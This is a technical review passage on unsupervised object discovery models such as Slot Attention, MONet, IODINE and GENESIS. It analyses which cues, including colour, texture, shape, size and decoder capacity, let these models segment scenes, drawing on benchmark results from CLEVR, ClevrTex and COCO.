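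### Why any slot can hold any object

Slot Attention applies the same functions with the same weights to every slot, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. Locatello and colleagues use these facts to prove that shuffling the features leaves the result unchanged, while shuffling the starting slots shuffles the final slots in the same way. If a sphere ends up in slot 2, it would have ended up in slot 5 had those two slots swapped starting values. No slot is reserved for spheres or for the left side of the image, and researchers can add slots after training by drawing more starting values from the same distribution.

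Giving each slot its own learned starting distribution removes this freedom and also lowered the object discovery score. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) similarly found that random starting values worked better than learned ones on CLEVR when the model had too many slots.

The attention step ignores the order of the features, so it has no information about which pixels are neighbours. The encoder therefore adds coordinates to every feature, and FG-ARI falls considerably without them.

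The same symmetry is also a drawback, because two identical slots always receive identical updates. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two identical queries for a cat in a picture with two cats. Both return the average of the cats' positions, where there may be no cat. Random starting values make the slots differ at first, but slots can become alike in later rounds. The paper cites an experiment with two objects and five slots in which the three spare slots became nearly identical.

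### The full autoencoder

For CLEVR, the encoder has four convolutional layers and produces a feature of 64 numbers for every pixel of a 128 × 128 image. Each feature depends only on the 17 × 17 square of pixels around its own pixel and on that pixel's coordinates. The attention step therefore starts from local colour, local edges and position, which are nearly enough to separate the solids in CLEVR. Any information about whole shapes has to come from the slots and the training of the network.

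The decoder is a spatial broadcast decoder like IODINE's. With seven slots of 64 numbers each, the model represents an image's 49,152 colour values with 448 numbers. Locatello and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 images. This took about a day on eight graphics processors, compared with a week for IODINE, which has to decode the image again in every round of inference.

### Results and controls

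Slot Attention reached an FG-ARI of 98.8 per cent on CLEVR6, the same as IODINE, and 91.3 on Multi-dSprites, nearly 15 points above IODINE. On Tetrominoes it averaged 99.5, but that excludes one failed run that divided the images into stripes. If that run had scored 0, the average of all five would have been about 80.

As a control, Locatello and colleagues replaced the attention step with Slot MLP, an ordinary network that outputs the slots in a fixed order. With the same kind of decoder and the same loss, it scored only 60.4 on CLEVR6 and 60.3 on Multi-dSprites. On Tetrominoes it averaged 25.1, with a standard deviation of 34.3. The decoder and the loss are therefore not enough by themselves. The control doesn't isolate the effect of competition between slots, because Slot MLP also differs in receiving a shrunken version of the features. The test that normalised over features instead of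 slots is better evidence of that effect.

Locatello and colleagues found that Slot Attention usually spread the background evenly over all slots. When they trained five models with eleven slots, only one put the background in a slot of its own. This supports the earlier guess about why Slot Attention's mIoU varies so much between runs. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (2023) suggests that the plain CLEVR background contains so little information that every slot can easily represent part of it.

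The model also handled more objects than it had seen in training. Locatello and colleagues trained it on scenes with up to six objects and tested it on scenes with up to ten, raising the number of slots from seven to eleven. Segmentation remained good, and extra rounds of attention improved it, especially in crowded scenes. However, *Spotlight Attention* (2023) reports that performance dropped as the number of rounds increased, so the benefit may depend on the set-up. Generalising from six objects to ten shows that the slots are reusable, but a network that had learned to group patches of colour could also generalise in this way.

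In a separate experiment, the network had to predict each object's shape, size, colour, material and position from a slot. Training matched the slots to the labels in whichever order gave the lowest error, and used no masks. The attention maps still separated the objects, with an ARI of 78.0 per cent on scenes with up to ten objects. This figure isn't comparable with the 98.8 per cent on CLEVR6, which comes from the decoder's masks on scenes with fewer objects.

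The same mechanism therefore learned to divide images in similar ways on two quite different tasks, redrawing an image and listing its contents, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. However, the labels for the listing task contained one entry for each solid, so they already specified what to count as an object, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

### Removing colour

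Slot Attention scored 98.5 per cent on the greyscale version of CLEVR6, almost the same as in colour. It therefore doesn't need hue to separate these objects, although the greyscale images still contain differences in brightness and shading.

The shapes in binarised Multi-dSprites are all white, so they don't differ in brightness either, only in outline and position. Slot Attention scored 69.4 there, 22 points below its score on the coloured version. IODINE and Relational N-EM scored about the same, so the difficulty isn't specific to one model.

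Some of the drop may come from the images and the score. Where two white shapes overlap, nothing in the image shows which is in front, so even a perfect observer would assign some pixels wrongly. The white scenes also contain fewer shapes than the coloured ones, and FG-ARI falls to 0 when a model merges the only two shapes in an image. On two-shape images, a model that separated the shapes perfectly in seven out of ten and merged them in the rest would average about 70.

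Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2022) avoided the first problem in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* by leaving overlapping areas out of the score. They trained Slot Attention on small black images containing the white outlines of a square and a triangle, and it scored 100 per cent. When they added a second, upside-down triangle, it scored 99.7 per cent. The shapes had the same colour and brightness, and their outlines often crossed, so the model must have used something about their form to tell them apart. But each shape always had the same size and orientation, so the model had only two or three outlines to learn.

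Slot Attention performed poorly on more varied shapes, scoring 8.9 per cent when each image paired a handwritten digit with a simple shape. Shrinking the digits alone raised the score to 36.5 per cent, and making them pure black and white alone raised it to 15.3. Both changes together raised it to 85.1, though the model still sometimes split an 8 into two circles. Löwe and colleagues suggest that the full-size digits were too large for the encoder's features to cover, and that grey tones caused a separate problem with the masks.

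### Good reconstructions without objects

Locatello and colleagues considered the striped run on Tetrominoes a minor problem because its high reconstruction error made it easy to spot during training. If this were always true, researchers could train several models and keep the one with the lowest error, without using the ground truth.

Löwe and colleagues found a case where choosing the model with the lowest reconstruction error would favour failed runs. They added a random grey background to each image of a square and a triangle, then trained the model eight times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Four runs separated the shapes perfectly, while the other four had an average FG-ARI of 20.8 per cent. The failed runs' average reconstruction error was about 44 per cent lower than that of the successful runs.

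Löwe and colleagues suspect that the failed models used the masks to control brightness. If one slot draws white everywhere and another draws black, giving the white slot a mask value of 0.3 produces a grey of 0.3. The masks can then reproduce the background accurately without marking objects. IODINE's loss discourages such blending, but Slot Attention adds the slots' colours together before comparing the result with the image, so its loss doesn't penalise blending. Grey tones alone can't fully explain the failures, since Slot Attention didn't have this problem on greyscale CLEVR6.

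Zhang and colleagues also saw runs that reconstructed images well without separating the objects. The attention maps in these runs divided every image into the same regions, regardless of its content. On the harder, textured scenes of ClevrTex, their five runs of Slot Attention averaged 52.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 14.9. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* reports frequent stripes on another dataset, PTR, and suggests that the model relies on coordinates when it can't identify the objects' patterns.

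These failures weaken the argument that models learn to divide scenes by object because doing so gives the best reconstruction. Dividing by object did give the best reconstruction on Tetrominoes, but not in the scenes with grey backgrounds. In those scenes, whether the model found objects depended on the random seed, and lower reconstruction error was associated with failing to find them.

Variation between runs also makes it hard to tell whether a new method is better. *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* (2026) compares two training methods using the same three seeds for each. On MOVi-C, switching methods raised FG-ARI for some seeds and lowered it for others, so the paper warns against treating the average change as a real effect. *LinSlot* (2026) reports that its method varies less between seeds than the alternatives on three CLEVR variants.

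### Changes to the attention step

Zhang and colleagues trace some of Slot Attention's problems to the way it splits features between slots. In the example with three features, slot 1 took 6 per cent of its content from a feature that belonged with slot 2. To test this, they gave the model five random vectors among 100 zero vectors and asked it to copy each random vector into its own slot. Slot Attention's typical error was 44 per cent of the vectors' standard deviation.

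Their remedy comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. Slot Attention normalises first over slots and then over features, and the second step changes the totals set by the first. In the earlier example, the first feature's weights become 0.47 and 0.11, which no longer add up to 1. The Sinkhorn algorithm repeats the two steps until both sets of totals are correct. Since an image has far more features than slots, Zhang and colleagues let the network learn the target totals, so that it can give the background less weight.

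Repeating the steps still can't separate identical slots. A further version, SA-MESH, adds a tiny amount of noise to the matching costs to break ties, then adjusts the costs in a few steps to turn slight preferences between assignments into clear ones. This reduced the error in the copying test to 24 per cent. The table gives the results on images, in per cent, with mIoU computed over objects only.

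| Version | FG-ARI, Multi-dSprites | mIoU, Multi-dSprites | FG-ARI, ClevrTex | mIoU, ClevrTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 92.2 | 24.3 | 52.8 ± 14.9 | 26.3 ± 14.9 |
| Repeated normalisation | 87.2 | 84.0 | 70.8 ± 5.8 | 35.3 ± 4.4 |
| SA-MESH | 95.6 | 86.2 | 79.0 ± 2.6 | 43.2 ± 4.0 |

On Multi-dSprites, SA-MESH gains only about three points of FG-ARI but more than 60 points of mIoU. Most of that improvement probably comes from keeping the background out of the object masks. On ClevrTex, SA-MESH also makes results much more consistent across runs.

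Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Slot Attention*, address a different weakness. In the original model, coordinates are measured from the edges of the image, so a cube on the left has different features from an identical cube on the right. Invariant Slot Attention gives each slot a position and a scale, which it computes from the centre and spread of the slot's attention map. It then measures every coordinate relative to the slot:

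relative position = (position in image − slot position) / slot scale.

A point at 0.6 has a relative position of 1 for a slot centred at 0.4 with a scale of 0.2, and so does a point at −0.4 for a slot centred at −0.5 with a scale of 0.1. The network can therefore learn the appearance of a cube's right edge once and recognise it at any place or size. The earlier description of a chair similarly separated its shape from its pose.

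On Tetrominoes, this model matched Slot Attention with two to four times fewer training images. It also did better when objects appeared only on the left in the training images but anywhere in the test images. On Objects Room, its scores were higher and varied less between seeds. Allowing for rotation as well brought little or no benefit, which Biza and colleagues attribute to their datasets showing three-dimensional scenes.

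*Spotlight Attention* instead encourages each slot to attend to one neighbourhood, and reports a gain of almost 10 per cent on ClevrTex. All these changes build in properties of most physical objects: each part belongs to one object, an object keeps its shape when it moves, and its parts lie close together. Evenly coloured patches have the same properties, so the better scores don't show whether a model has learned to find objects or patches.

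### What a benchmark score can establish

Slot Attention's result on CLEVR6 shows that a network can learn to divide these images by object when its loss contains no labels. It is weaker evidence that unlabelled images alone are enough, because the ground truth influenced the choice of settings, as it did with IODINE. Locatello and colleagues set the number of slots just above the largest number of objects in each dataset, and they tuned settings such as the learning rate by FG-ARI on 320 CLEVR images.

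Benchmark scores also can't show which cue a model used to produce a good mask, because on CLEVR grouping by colour and nearness gives almost the same masks as grouping by object. Training more models on the same scenes would not change this.

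## Experiments that change the scene: texture, colour, shape and size

Researchers can find out which cue a model depends on by changing one cue, keeping the rest of the scene the same, and retraining the model. Two groups have done this on a large scale. Karazija and colleagues made CLEVR-like scenes harder by adding photographic materials, which produced the ClevrTex dataset, while Yang and Yang simplified photographs by removing one complication at a time.

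### Adding texture

Karazija and colleagues trained ten models three times each on CLEVR and on ClevrTex, then tested those trained on ClevrTex on the unfamiliar shapes and materials of OOD and the camouflaged objects of CAMO. The table gives the average mIoU of eight models, in per cent, and its last column gives the squared reconstruction error, where lower is better. Two of the models are new here. GNM is a box model that also learns a prior for the whole scene, and DTI-Sprites composes images from a learned dictionary of small cut-out pictures that it can transform.

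| Model | CLEVR | ClevrTex | OOD | CAMO | Error on ClevrTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 59.9 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 17.6 | 383 |
| DTI-Sprites | 48.7 | 33.8 | 32.6 | 27.5 | 438 |
| IODINE | 45.1 | 29.2 | 26.3 | 17.5 | 340 |
| Slot Attention | 36.6 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 254 |
| MONet | 30.7 | 19.8 | 19.3 | 10.5 | 146 |
| SPACE | 26.3 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 298 |
| GENESIS-V2 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 315 |
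| SPAIR* | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,101 |

All eight models scored lower on ClevrTex than on CLEVR. SPAIR*, the best of them on CLEVR, found no objects on ClevrTex and reconstructed only the background. Karazija and colleagues suspect that processing objects one after another made its training signal too noisy. If so, its score of 0 reflects failed training more than a reliance on colour.

Slot Attention's 14-point drop is smaller than the spread between its runs on CLEVR. The effect of texture is clearer in its FG-ARI, which was 95.9 per cent on CLEVR in these experiments but 52.8 per cent on ClevrTex in the runs by Zhang and colleagues.

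Tuning also affects the scores. A tenth model, eMORL, which refines its slots in rounds as IODINE does, first scored 12.6 per cent on ClevrTex. Its developers then updated their code and raised the score to 30.2 per cent, above IODINE's. Some of the other low scores might also rise with more tuning.

Karazija and colleagues examined the masks and found that the layer models mostly captured regions of consistent colour. These regions matched objects only occasionally, where the materials were simple. Large background patterns, or a change of lighting across an object, led the models to split one thing into several.

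A small example shows why a reconstruction loss can favour such masks. Suppose two objects each have a dark half with a brightness of 0.2 and a light half with a brightness of 0.8, and each slot can draw only one brightness. If each slot takes one object, the best it can do is draw 0.5 everywhere, which gives a squared error of 0.09 at every pixel. If one slot takes both dark halves and the other takes both light halves, the error is 0. Real slots can draw more than one shade, but the loss still pushes towards such masks whenever a pattern is too complex for a slot to store. This effect should be weaker for very fine patterns, because the masks would have to follow every speck, and a slot has to describe its mask as well as its colours.

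The results on CAMO fit this account. Models that had partly worked on ClevrTex tended to use different slots for the lighter and darker parts of a camouflaged scene. GNM lost more than half its score, so it had depended heavily on objects looking different from their surroundings. Slot Attention lost less than three points, but its score was already so low that the small drop is weak evidence that it could use shadows. DTI-Sprites did best, though Karazija and colleagues considered no model's result satisfactory.

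Unfamiliar shapes and materials hurt performance much less. GNM reconstructed the new objects with shapes and materials it had memorised in training, yet its mIoU fell by less than two points. A model can therefore locate an object reasonably well even when it cannot reconstruct it accurately.

### Textured objects and textured backgrounds

ClevrTex changes both the objects and the background. Its PlainBG variant simplifies the background, VarBG simplifies the objects, and GrassBG reduces only the variety of backgrounds. The table again gives mIoU in per cent.

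| Model | PlainBG | VarBG | GrassBG | ClevrTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 26.5 | 49.8 | 53.2 | 42.3 |
| DTI-Sprites | 36.0 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 33.8 |
| IODINE | 23.8 | 39.9 | 25.8 | 29.2 |
| Slot Attention | – | 62.6 | 12.9 | 22.6 |
| MONet | 38.7 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 19.8 |
| SPACE | 32.0 | 16.1 | 33.9 | 9.1 |

This report omits the figure because the published results give Slot Attention and SPAIR* exactly the same mIoU and the same error on PlainBG, which is probably a copying mistake.

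VarBG has the same kinds of background as ClevrTex, but its objects are plainly coloured. All six models in the table did better on VarBG, and Slot Attention's score was 40 points higher. The most likely reason is the even colour of the objects. VarBG's images were not easier to reconstruct overall, since Slot Attention's reconstruction error was 257 on VarBG and 254 on ClevrTex. VarBG also has fewer than half as many images, so the amount of training data does not explain the higher score.

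Slot Attention did better on VarBG than on CLEVR, which is odd because CLEVR's background is plain. One possible reason is that a complicated background, unlike a plain floor, is easier to reproduce if one slot specialises in it. The difference could also be due to chance, since Karazija and colleagues give no spread for the variants and a single good run of Slot Attention on CLEVR could have scored as high.

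Results on PlainBG are less consistent. Compared with CLEVR, textured objects cut GNM's score by more than half and IODINE's by nearly half. Karazija and colleagues write that all the methods do worse on PlainBG than on CLEVR, but MONet, SPACE and GENESIS-V2 do better by their mIoU figures. For MONet and SPACE, the difference is smaller than the spread between runs on CLEVR. GNM and IODINE also score lower on PlainBG than on ClevrTex, although ClevrTex adds a harder background. This may be due to the smaller training set or to noise, so small differences between the variants mean little.

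A constant background helped models with a separate network that can memorise it. SPACE's score rose from 9 per cent on ClevrTex to 34 per cent on GrassBG, and GNM's rose from 42 to 53 per cent. The score of Slot Attention, which has no separate network for the background, fell.

### Good masks from poor reconstructions

GNM had the best masks on ClevrTex but one of the largest reconstruction errors. MONet had the smallest error, well under half of GNM's, but its mIoU was also less than half of GNM's. Karazija and colleagues offer two reasons for this. GNM has to fit each object into a compact region, so it can't collect all the dark patches in a scene into one slot. It also has a simple background model, which uses little capacity to reproduce the background. They suggest that ignoring confusing details may help a model segment a scene.

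This makes sense in terms of natural latents, which summarise what the parts of an object share. You can predict almost nothing about the exact grain in one corner of a brick-covered cube from the grain in another, so such a summary would leave it out. Squared error includes all of that grain, so a model may lower it by reproducing texture without learning anything that helps it group the parts that belong together. Löwe and colleagues found a similar mismatch between runs of a single model. The Slot Attention runs that failed to separate shapes had lower error than those that succeeded.

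However, poor reconstruction alone does not make a model find objects. SPAIR* had by far the largest reconstruction error and found none. GNM also differs from MONet in its bounding boxes, prior and background network, so comparing the two can't show how much any one of these differences matters.

### Making photographs simpler

Yang and Yang started from the observation that AIR, MONet, IODINE and Slot Attention fail on real images, even with the backgrounds blacked out. Their synthetic datasets were versions of dSprites, Tetrominoes and CLEVR. Their real datasets were YCB (household objects used in robotics research), ScanNet (indoor rooms) and COCO. They shrank every image to 128 × 128 pixels and trained more than 130 models, including those trained on altered versions of the real datasets.

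The main score is average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with each mask's average value used as the model's confidence. Slot Attention scored 91.7 per cent on CLEVR, 9.2 on YCB, 5.7 on ScanNet and 0.8 on COCO. Among the unsupervised models, MONet did best on ScanNet and COCO, with 24.8 and 11.8. Mask R-CNN, which was trained on human-drawn masks, scored 62.9 on YCB and 46.0 on COCO, so the images contain enough information for a supervised network to find many of the objects.

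Yang and Yang then tried more than ten measures of how the two groups of datasets differ and kept the four that best separated real images from synthetic ones. Two of the four describe a single object.

*Object colour gradient* measures how much brightness changes inside an object. After converting the image to grey with Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, they compute

gradient = average of |∇Y(*i*)| / 255 over the pixels *i* inside the object,

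leaving out its boundary. An evenly coloured object scores 0.

*Object shape concavity* measures how far the outline departs from a convex one:

concavity = 1 − (area of the object) / (area of the smallest convex shape around it).

An L-shaped Tetris piece covers four squares, and the smallest convex shape around it covers five, so its concavity is 0.2. A filled circle has a concavity of 0.

The other two measures compare the objects in one image. *Inter-object colour similarity* takes the average colour of each object and the average distance *d* between these colours:

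similarity = 1 − *d* / (255√3).

The divisor is the distance between black and white, which is the largest possible distance between two colours. Two objects with the same average colour score 1, while a pure red object and a pure blue one score about 0.18.

*Inter-object shape variation* is mainly a measure of size. It compares the diagonals of the boxes around the objects:

variation = average difference in diagonal length / (255√2).

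Under this formula, a box 30 pixels wide and 40 high doesn't differ from one 40 wide and 30 high, because both diagonals are 50 pixels long. In the journal version, Yang and Yang compare the diagonals as vectors instead, so differences in proportion count too.

Real objects had stronger colour gradients and more irregular outlines than synthetic ones. Objects in the same real image also tended to be closer in colour and further apart in size. A difference between datasets doesn't show what causes a failure, so Yang and Yang removed each one in turn and trained the models again:

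- **Even colour:** they filled each object with its own average colour.
- **Convex outline:** they enlarged each object to the smallest convex shape around it, and filled the gaps by shifting the object's own pixels.
- **Distinctive texture:** they covered each object with one of six blotchy textures, chosen for their contrasting colours, and never used the same texture twice in one image.
- **Equal size:** they scaled the objects so that their boxes had roughly the same diagonal.

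The table shows average precision on COCO, in per cent, after different combinations of these changes. The last row gives the same models' scores on CLEVR.

| Change to the COCO images | AIR | MONet | IODINE | Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Even colour | 2.9 | 34.5 | 42.8 | 7.2 |
| Convex outline | 3.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Distinctive texture | 7.4 | 80.0 | 40.8 | 31.8 |
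| Equal size | 12.9 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Convex outline and equal size | 20.0 | 26.1 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
| Even colour and distinctive texture | 12.4 | 66.1 | 55.1 | 22.1 |
| All except even colour | 29.4 | 86.9 | 64.3 | 84.2 |
| All four | 36.4 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 83.7 |
| *CLEVR, for comparison* | 46.4 | 39.0 | 82.8 | 91.7 |

With all four changes, two of the models perform as well on real images as on synthetic ones, although Yang and Yang draw this conclusion about the models as a whole. Averaged over three datasets of each kind, MONet scores 75 per cent on real images and 65 on synthetic ones, and IODINE scores 77 and 76. Slot Attention comes close, with 79 on real images and 93 on synthetic ones, but AIR reaches only 24 on real images, compared with 39 on synthetic ones.

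### Each model needs different cues

MONet depends mostly on colour differences between objects. Distinctive textures alone raised its score on COCO to 80 per cent, twice its score on CLEVR, where two objects in a scene can share a colour. Changing shapes or sizes alone made little difference. Yang and Yang found that uniform colours mainly stopped MONet from splitting objects, while contrasting textures mainly stopped it from merging them.

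On YCB, even colour within each object raised IODINE's score from 1.8 to 76.8, while distinctive textures raised it only to 32.4. On COCO the two changes helped about equally. Yang and Yang suggest that IODINE's penalty on the information in each slot favours regular shapes, so the model is less likely to merge objects and its main problem is splitting them.

AIR needed objects of similar size. With even, distinctive colours and convex outlines, it reached only 10.8 per cent on COCO, and making the sizes equal too raised this to 36.4 per cent. The narrow prior on the size of AIR's boxes may explain this, because it penalised scenes with one large and one small object. This explanation is inferred from the implementation details, and AIR's results varied a great deal between runs.

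Slot Attention responded to all four changes, and its results on COCO show how much their effects depend on one another. Distinctive textures alone gave 31.8 per cent and convex outlines alone gave 2.6 per cent. Together they gave 67.4 per cent, and equal sizes raised that to 84.2 per cent. Replacing the textures with even colours then made no real difference. Slot Attention therefore did not require single-coloured objects, as long as the objects contrasted with one another and had simple outlines and similar sizes. Yang and Yang point out that Slot Attention's features combine colour with coordinates, which may explain why both colour and shape affect its results.

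Some of the individual numbers are unreliable. On COCO, MONet's score fell from 34.5 to 10.5 when evenly coloured objects were also given convex outlines, but the standard deviation over three runs was 24.3, so some runs probably succeeded while others failed completely. The large effects of colour are much more reliable because they appear across datasets and models.

The journal version adds more than 70 models and restores the real backgrounds. With these backgrounds, Slot Attention's average precision fell to 0.0 on YCB and COCO and 1.8 on ScanNet, compared with 92.6 on CLEVR with its own background. Yang and Yang then replaced each real background with its average colour. On COCO, the share of images in which Slot Attention found the background rose from 0.1 to 99.7 per cent, but its precision on the objects rose only to 8.2. An easy background therefore solves the problem of separating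 objects from the background, but not the different problem of separating objects from one another.

Even Mask R-CNN scored only 11.3 per cent on COCO with the backgrounds restored. The task is hard for any network because the images are small and there are only about 10,000 training examples. We therefore can't judge from the near-zero scores of the models trained without labels how well the same methods would do with sharper images and far more of them.

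### Painting along the true outlines

All four changes to the objects used the human-drawn masks. To give each object its own texture, Yang and Yang had to know where each object ended, and the texture then made that information visible in the image. High scores on the altered images show that these cues are enough for the models to succeed, but not that the original photographs contain nothing a network could use to learn about objects.

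The distinctive textures were an especially strong cue for separating objects. There were six of them, no image used one twice, and MONet and Slot Attention each had seven slots. A network could get nearly perfect masks by learning to recognise the six textures and giving each one a slot, without learning that objects are compact or even connected. This may be why MONet did better on altered photographs than on CLEVR.

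A more decisive experiment would be to paint the same textures along the wrong outlines, so that each patch covered half of one object and half of its neighbour. A model that segmented by texture would output the patches, while one that could use other evidence might still output the objects. Yang and Yang always painted along the true outlines, so texture boundaries never conflicted with object boundaries in their experiments.

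The results are still much easier to explain if the models succeeded on CLEVR by using differences in colour than if they found objects because objects are natural units. In the second case, they should have coped when one cue disappeared and others remained. A photograph of a mug on a table still has edges, shading and a familiar shape, and the models had thousands of such images to learn from, yet they mostly failed until researchers restored the colour contrast. The textured scenes of ClevrTex support the same explanation, since its objects are as separate and rigid as CLEVR's and only their appearance is harder.

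Slot Attention's results on altered COCO images are the best evidence against an explanation based on colour alone, because outline and size made such a large difference. But convex outlines and similar sizes also make a region easy for a slot to describe. These models may be responding to how hard a region is to describe, with colour usually contributing most to that difficulty.

The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that different learners will converge on the same abstractions. These four models mostly do on CLEVR, but their results differ on photographs. MONet groups by colour, AIR covers single objects with several boxes, and Slot Attention finds rough locations without the right shapes. The simplest explanation for their agreement on CLEVR is that colour, outline and size all pick out the same regions there. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that Wentworth and Lorell's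 theorem concerns observers who predict the world equally well, and that none of these models predicts photographs well. That reply protects the hypothesis, but it also means the models' agreement on CLEVR can't be much evidence for it.

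## Experiments that change the model: decoder capacity and number of slots

Dividing an image among slots lowers an autoencoder's loss only when a single slot is too limited to reproduce the whole image but can still reproduce a simple region. How much a slot can represent depends on its size and on the decoder, both of which the researcher chooses. Researchers can therefore change the model, keep the images the same, and test whether the model still finds objects.

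### When dividing an image lowers the loss

Suppose an image contains three solids, and a slot needs eight numbers to describe one solid or any piece of one. The table shows how much of the image the model fails to reconstruct, measured in solids, for different slot sizes and ways of dividing the image.

| Division | 4 numbers per slot | 8 numbers | 16 numbers | 24 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
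| One slot takes everything | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three slots, each with halves of two solids | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three slots, each with one solid | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each slot holds eight numbers, dividing the scene by object is the only perfect solution. With 16 numbers per slot, mixing halves of different objects works equally well, and with 24, a single slot is enough.

The information penalty in a variational autoencoder solves only part of this problem. It discourages the mixed halves, because describing six halves takes 48 numbers, while describing three whole solids takes 24. But the three solids take 24 numbers whether or not they share a slot, so the penalty does not favor separating them.

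### Widening the bottleneck in GENESIS

Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) tested the capacity argument in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*. They used GENESIS, which has one autoencoder for masks and another for appearance, and changed only the appearance autoencoder. They first kept its original spatial broadcast decoder and varied the length of the autoencoder's vector from 1 to 256. They then replaced the autoencoder with a more powerful encoder and decoder, like those GENESIS uses for masks, and varied the vector's length from 1 to 16. They trained three models for each setting on each of Multi-dSprites, ShapeStacks and Objects Room, 90 models in all.

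With the broadcast decoder, GENESIS segmented the scenes at every vector size, doing slightly worse only when the vector was very small. With the more powerful decoder, it segmented them only within a narrow range of small vector sizes. When the vectors were larger, the model consistently put the whole image in one component, often while still reconstructing it well.

To see why, Engelcke and colleagues trained each appearance autoencoder alone, so it had to reproduce the whole image from one vector. GENESIS trains towards a target reconstruction error, which they set at 0.5655. The table shows the error on Multi-dSprites after 500,000 training steps, or the number of steps needed to reach the target.

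| Numbers in the vector | Broadcast decoder | More powerful version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5885 | 0.6008 |
| 4 | 0.5763 | 0.5753 |
| 8 | 0.5730 | 0.5697 |
| 16 | 0.5697 | 0.5660 |
| 32 | 0.5676 | Target reached in 79,000 steps |
| 256 | 0.5674 | Target reached in 8,000 steps |

The broadcast decoder never reached the target, and vectors of more than 32 numbers barely helped. The decoder's structure was therefore the bottleneck, which explains why the size of the vector hardly affected segmentation. The more powerful decoder's structure didn't impose this limit, so only a small vector could make GENESIS divide the image.

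Engelcke and colleagues' experiment with GENESIS is the clearest evidence that limited capacity causes the model to divide a scene among its slots, because the division collapsed when they removed the limit and kept the same images. The experiment doesn't isolate the decoder's effect, since the more powerful version also had a new encoder. Engelcke and colleagues expect the same effect in MONet, IODINE and the box models, but they tested only GENESIS.

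A bottleneck works well when the parts of a scene are about equally complicated. In a real room, the walls may be plain while the furniture has elaborate patterns. If each slot has enough capacity for a patterned sofa, one slot might hold both a wall and a plain table, but if each has only enough for the wall, the model would have to split the sofa across several slots.

### Why the broadcast decoder prefers simple regions

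Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, introduced this decoder to help a network represent an object's position separately from its other properties. Every image position receives the same vector *z*, and only the coordinates *x* and *y* differ. Apart from effects near the edges, the decoder's small convolutional network therefore computes

colour at (*x*, *y*) = *f*(*z*, *x*, *y*),

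with the same function *f* everywhere. In models such as IODINE and Slot Attention, it computes the mask in the same way.

An even red colour is easy to produce because *f* can ignore the coordinates. A round mask is also easy. If *z* contains a centre (*a*, *b*) and a radius *r*, the mask is 1 wherever (*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)² < *r*², and 0 elsewhere. Two separate discs need a second centre and radius, and *f* has to combine the two tests. A chessboard with eight squares across is harder still, because *f* has to switch between black and white seven times along each row. The decoder therefore favours compact, evenly coloured regions, whether or not they are objects. It can learn a complicated pattern that recurs in every training image by storing it in its weights.

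The layer sizes that Engelcke and colleagues list for the two GENESIS decoders imply about 33,000 weights for the broadcast decoder and 985,000 for the other, given a vector of 16 numbers. More than half of the larger decoder's weights are in its first layer, which has separate weights for each position. This lets the decoder learn a pattern for one part of the image without fitting that pattern into a single function of the coordinates.

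The broadcast decoder is worse in some respects, but Watters and colleagues report that it improved reconstruction, particularly in datasets with small objects. A decoder that can draw one small object well but not a whole scene is close to what the capacity argument requires.

### Drawing shape and appearance together

MONet uses an attention network to produce the masks and a separate autoencoder to fill in the colours, whereas Slot Attention uses a single decoder to produce both from the same slot. In *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) compared these models on textured versions of Multi-dSprites and CLEVR. They used a neural network to repaint each image in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, then restored the plain background so that only the objects kept the new texture.

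MONet reconstructed these images more accurately than Slot Attention but segmented them much worse. Its masks picked out pixels of similar colour, and its autoencoder filled each mask with a plain colour. One slot could therefore contain fragments of several objects, which Papa and colleagues call hyper-segmentation. Slot Attention blurred the texture and sometimes split an object, but it did not put pieces of distant objects in the same slot.

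MONet's attention network can easily produce masks made of scattered fragments, so little in its training discourages them. Papa and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 5 for the penalty on masks that MONet's autoencoder can't reproduce, and made other changes, but hyper-segmentation persisted even when the reconstructions became blurred. Slot Attention's broadcast decoder has to produce the fragments from the slot itself, which is much harder.

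Papa and colleagues conclude that models should use one module for both shape and appearance. That is plausible, but MONet and Slot Attention also differ in how they find objects and in their losses. A better test would change only the number of modules within one model.

They also varied the size of the vector alone, from 8 to 128 numbers in MONet and from 32 to 512 in Slot Attention. Segmentation did not change significantly in either model, and reconstruction improved only slightly before levelling off. Both models use broadcast decoders, so this agrees with the results for GENESIS, where the size of the vector mattered much less with a broadcast decoder than with a more powerful one.

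Segmentation and reconstruction both improved when Papa and colleagues gave Slot Attention a much deeper encoder and decoder and slots of 512 numbers. By contrast, more capacity caused GENESIS to collapse. The simplest explanation is that the original Slot Attention network was below the best capacity and too weak to describe a whole textured object, while the larger one could describe texture better but still not a whole scene. Because the encoder, decoder and slots all changed together, the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

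### Decoders that use all the slots at once

SLATE, a slot model from 2021, has a far more powerful decoder than Slot Attention's and still separates objects. It first turns the image into a grid of tokens, each taken from a learned list of small image patterns. Slot Attention produces the slots, and a transformer then predicts the tokens one at a time, using all the slots and the tokens that came before:

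*p*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | slots) = *p*(*t*₁ | slots) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁, slots).

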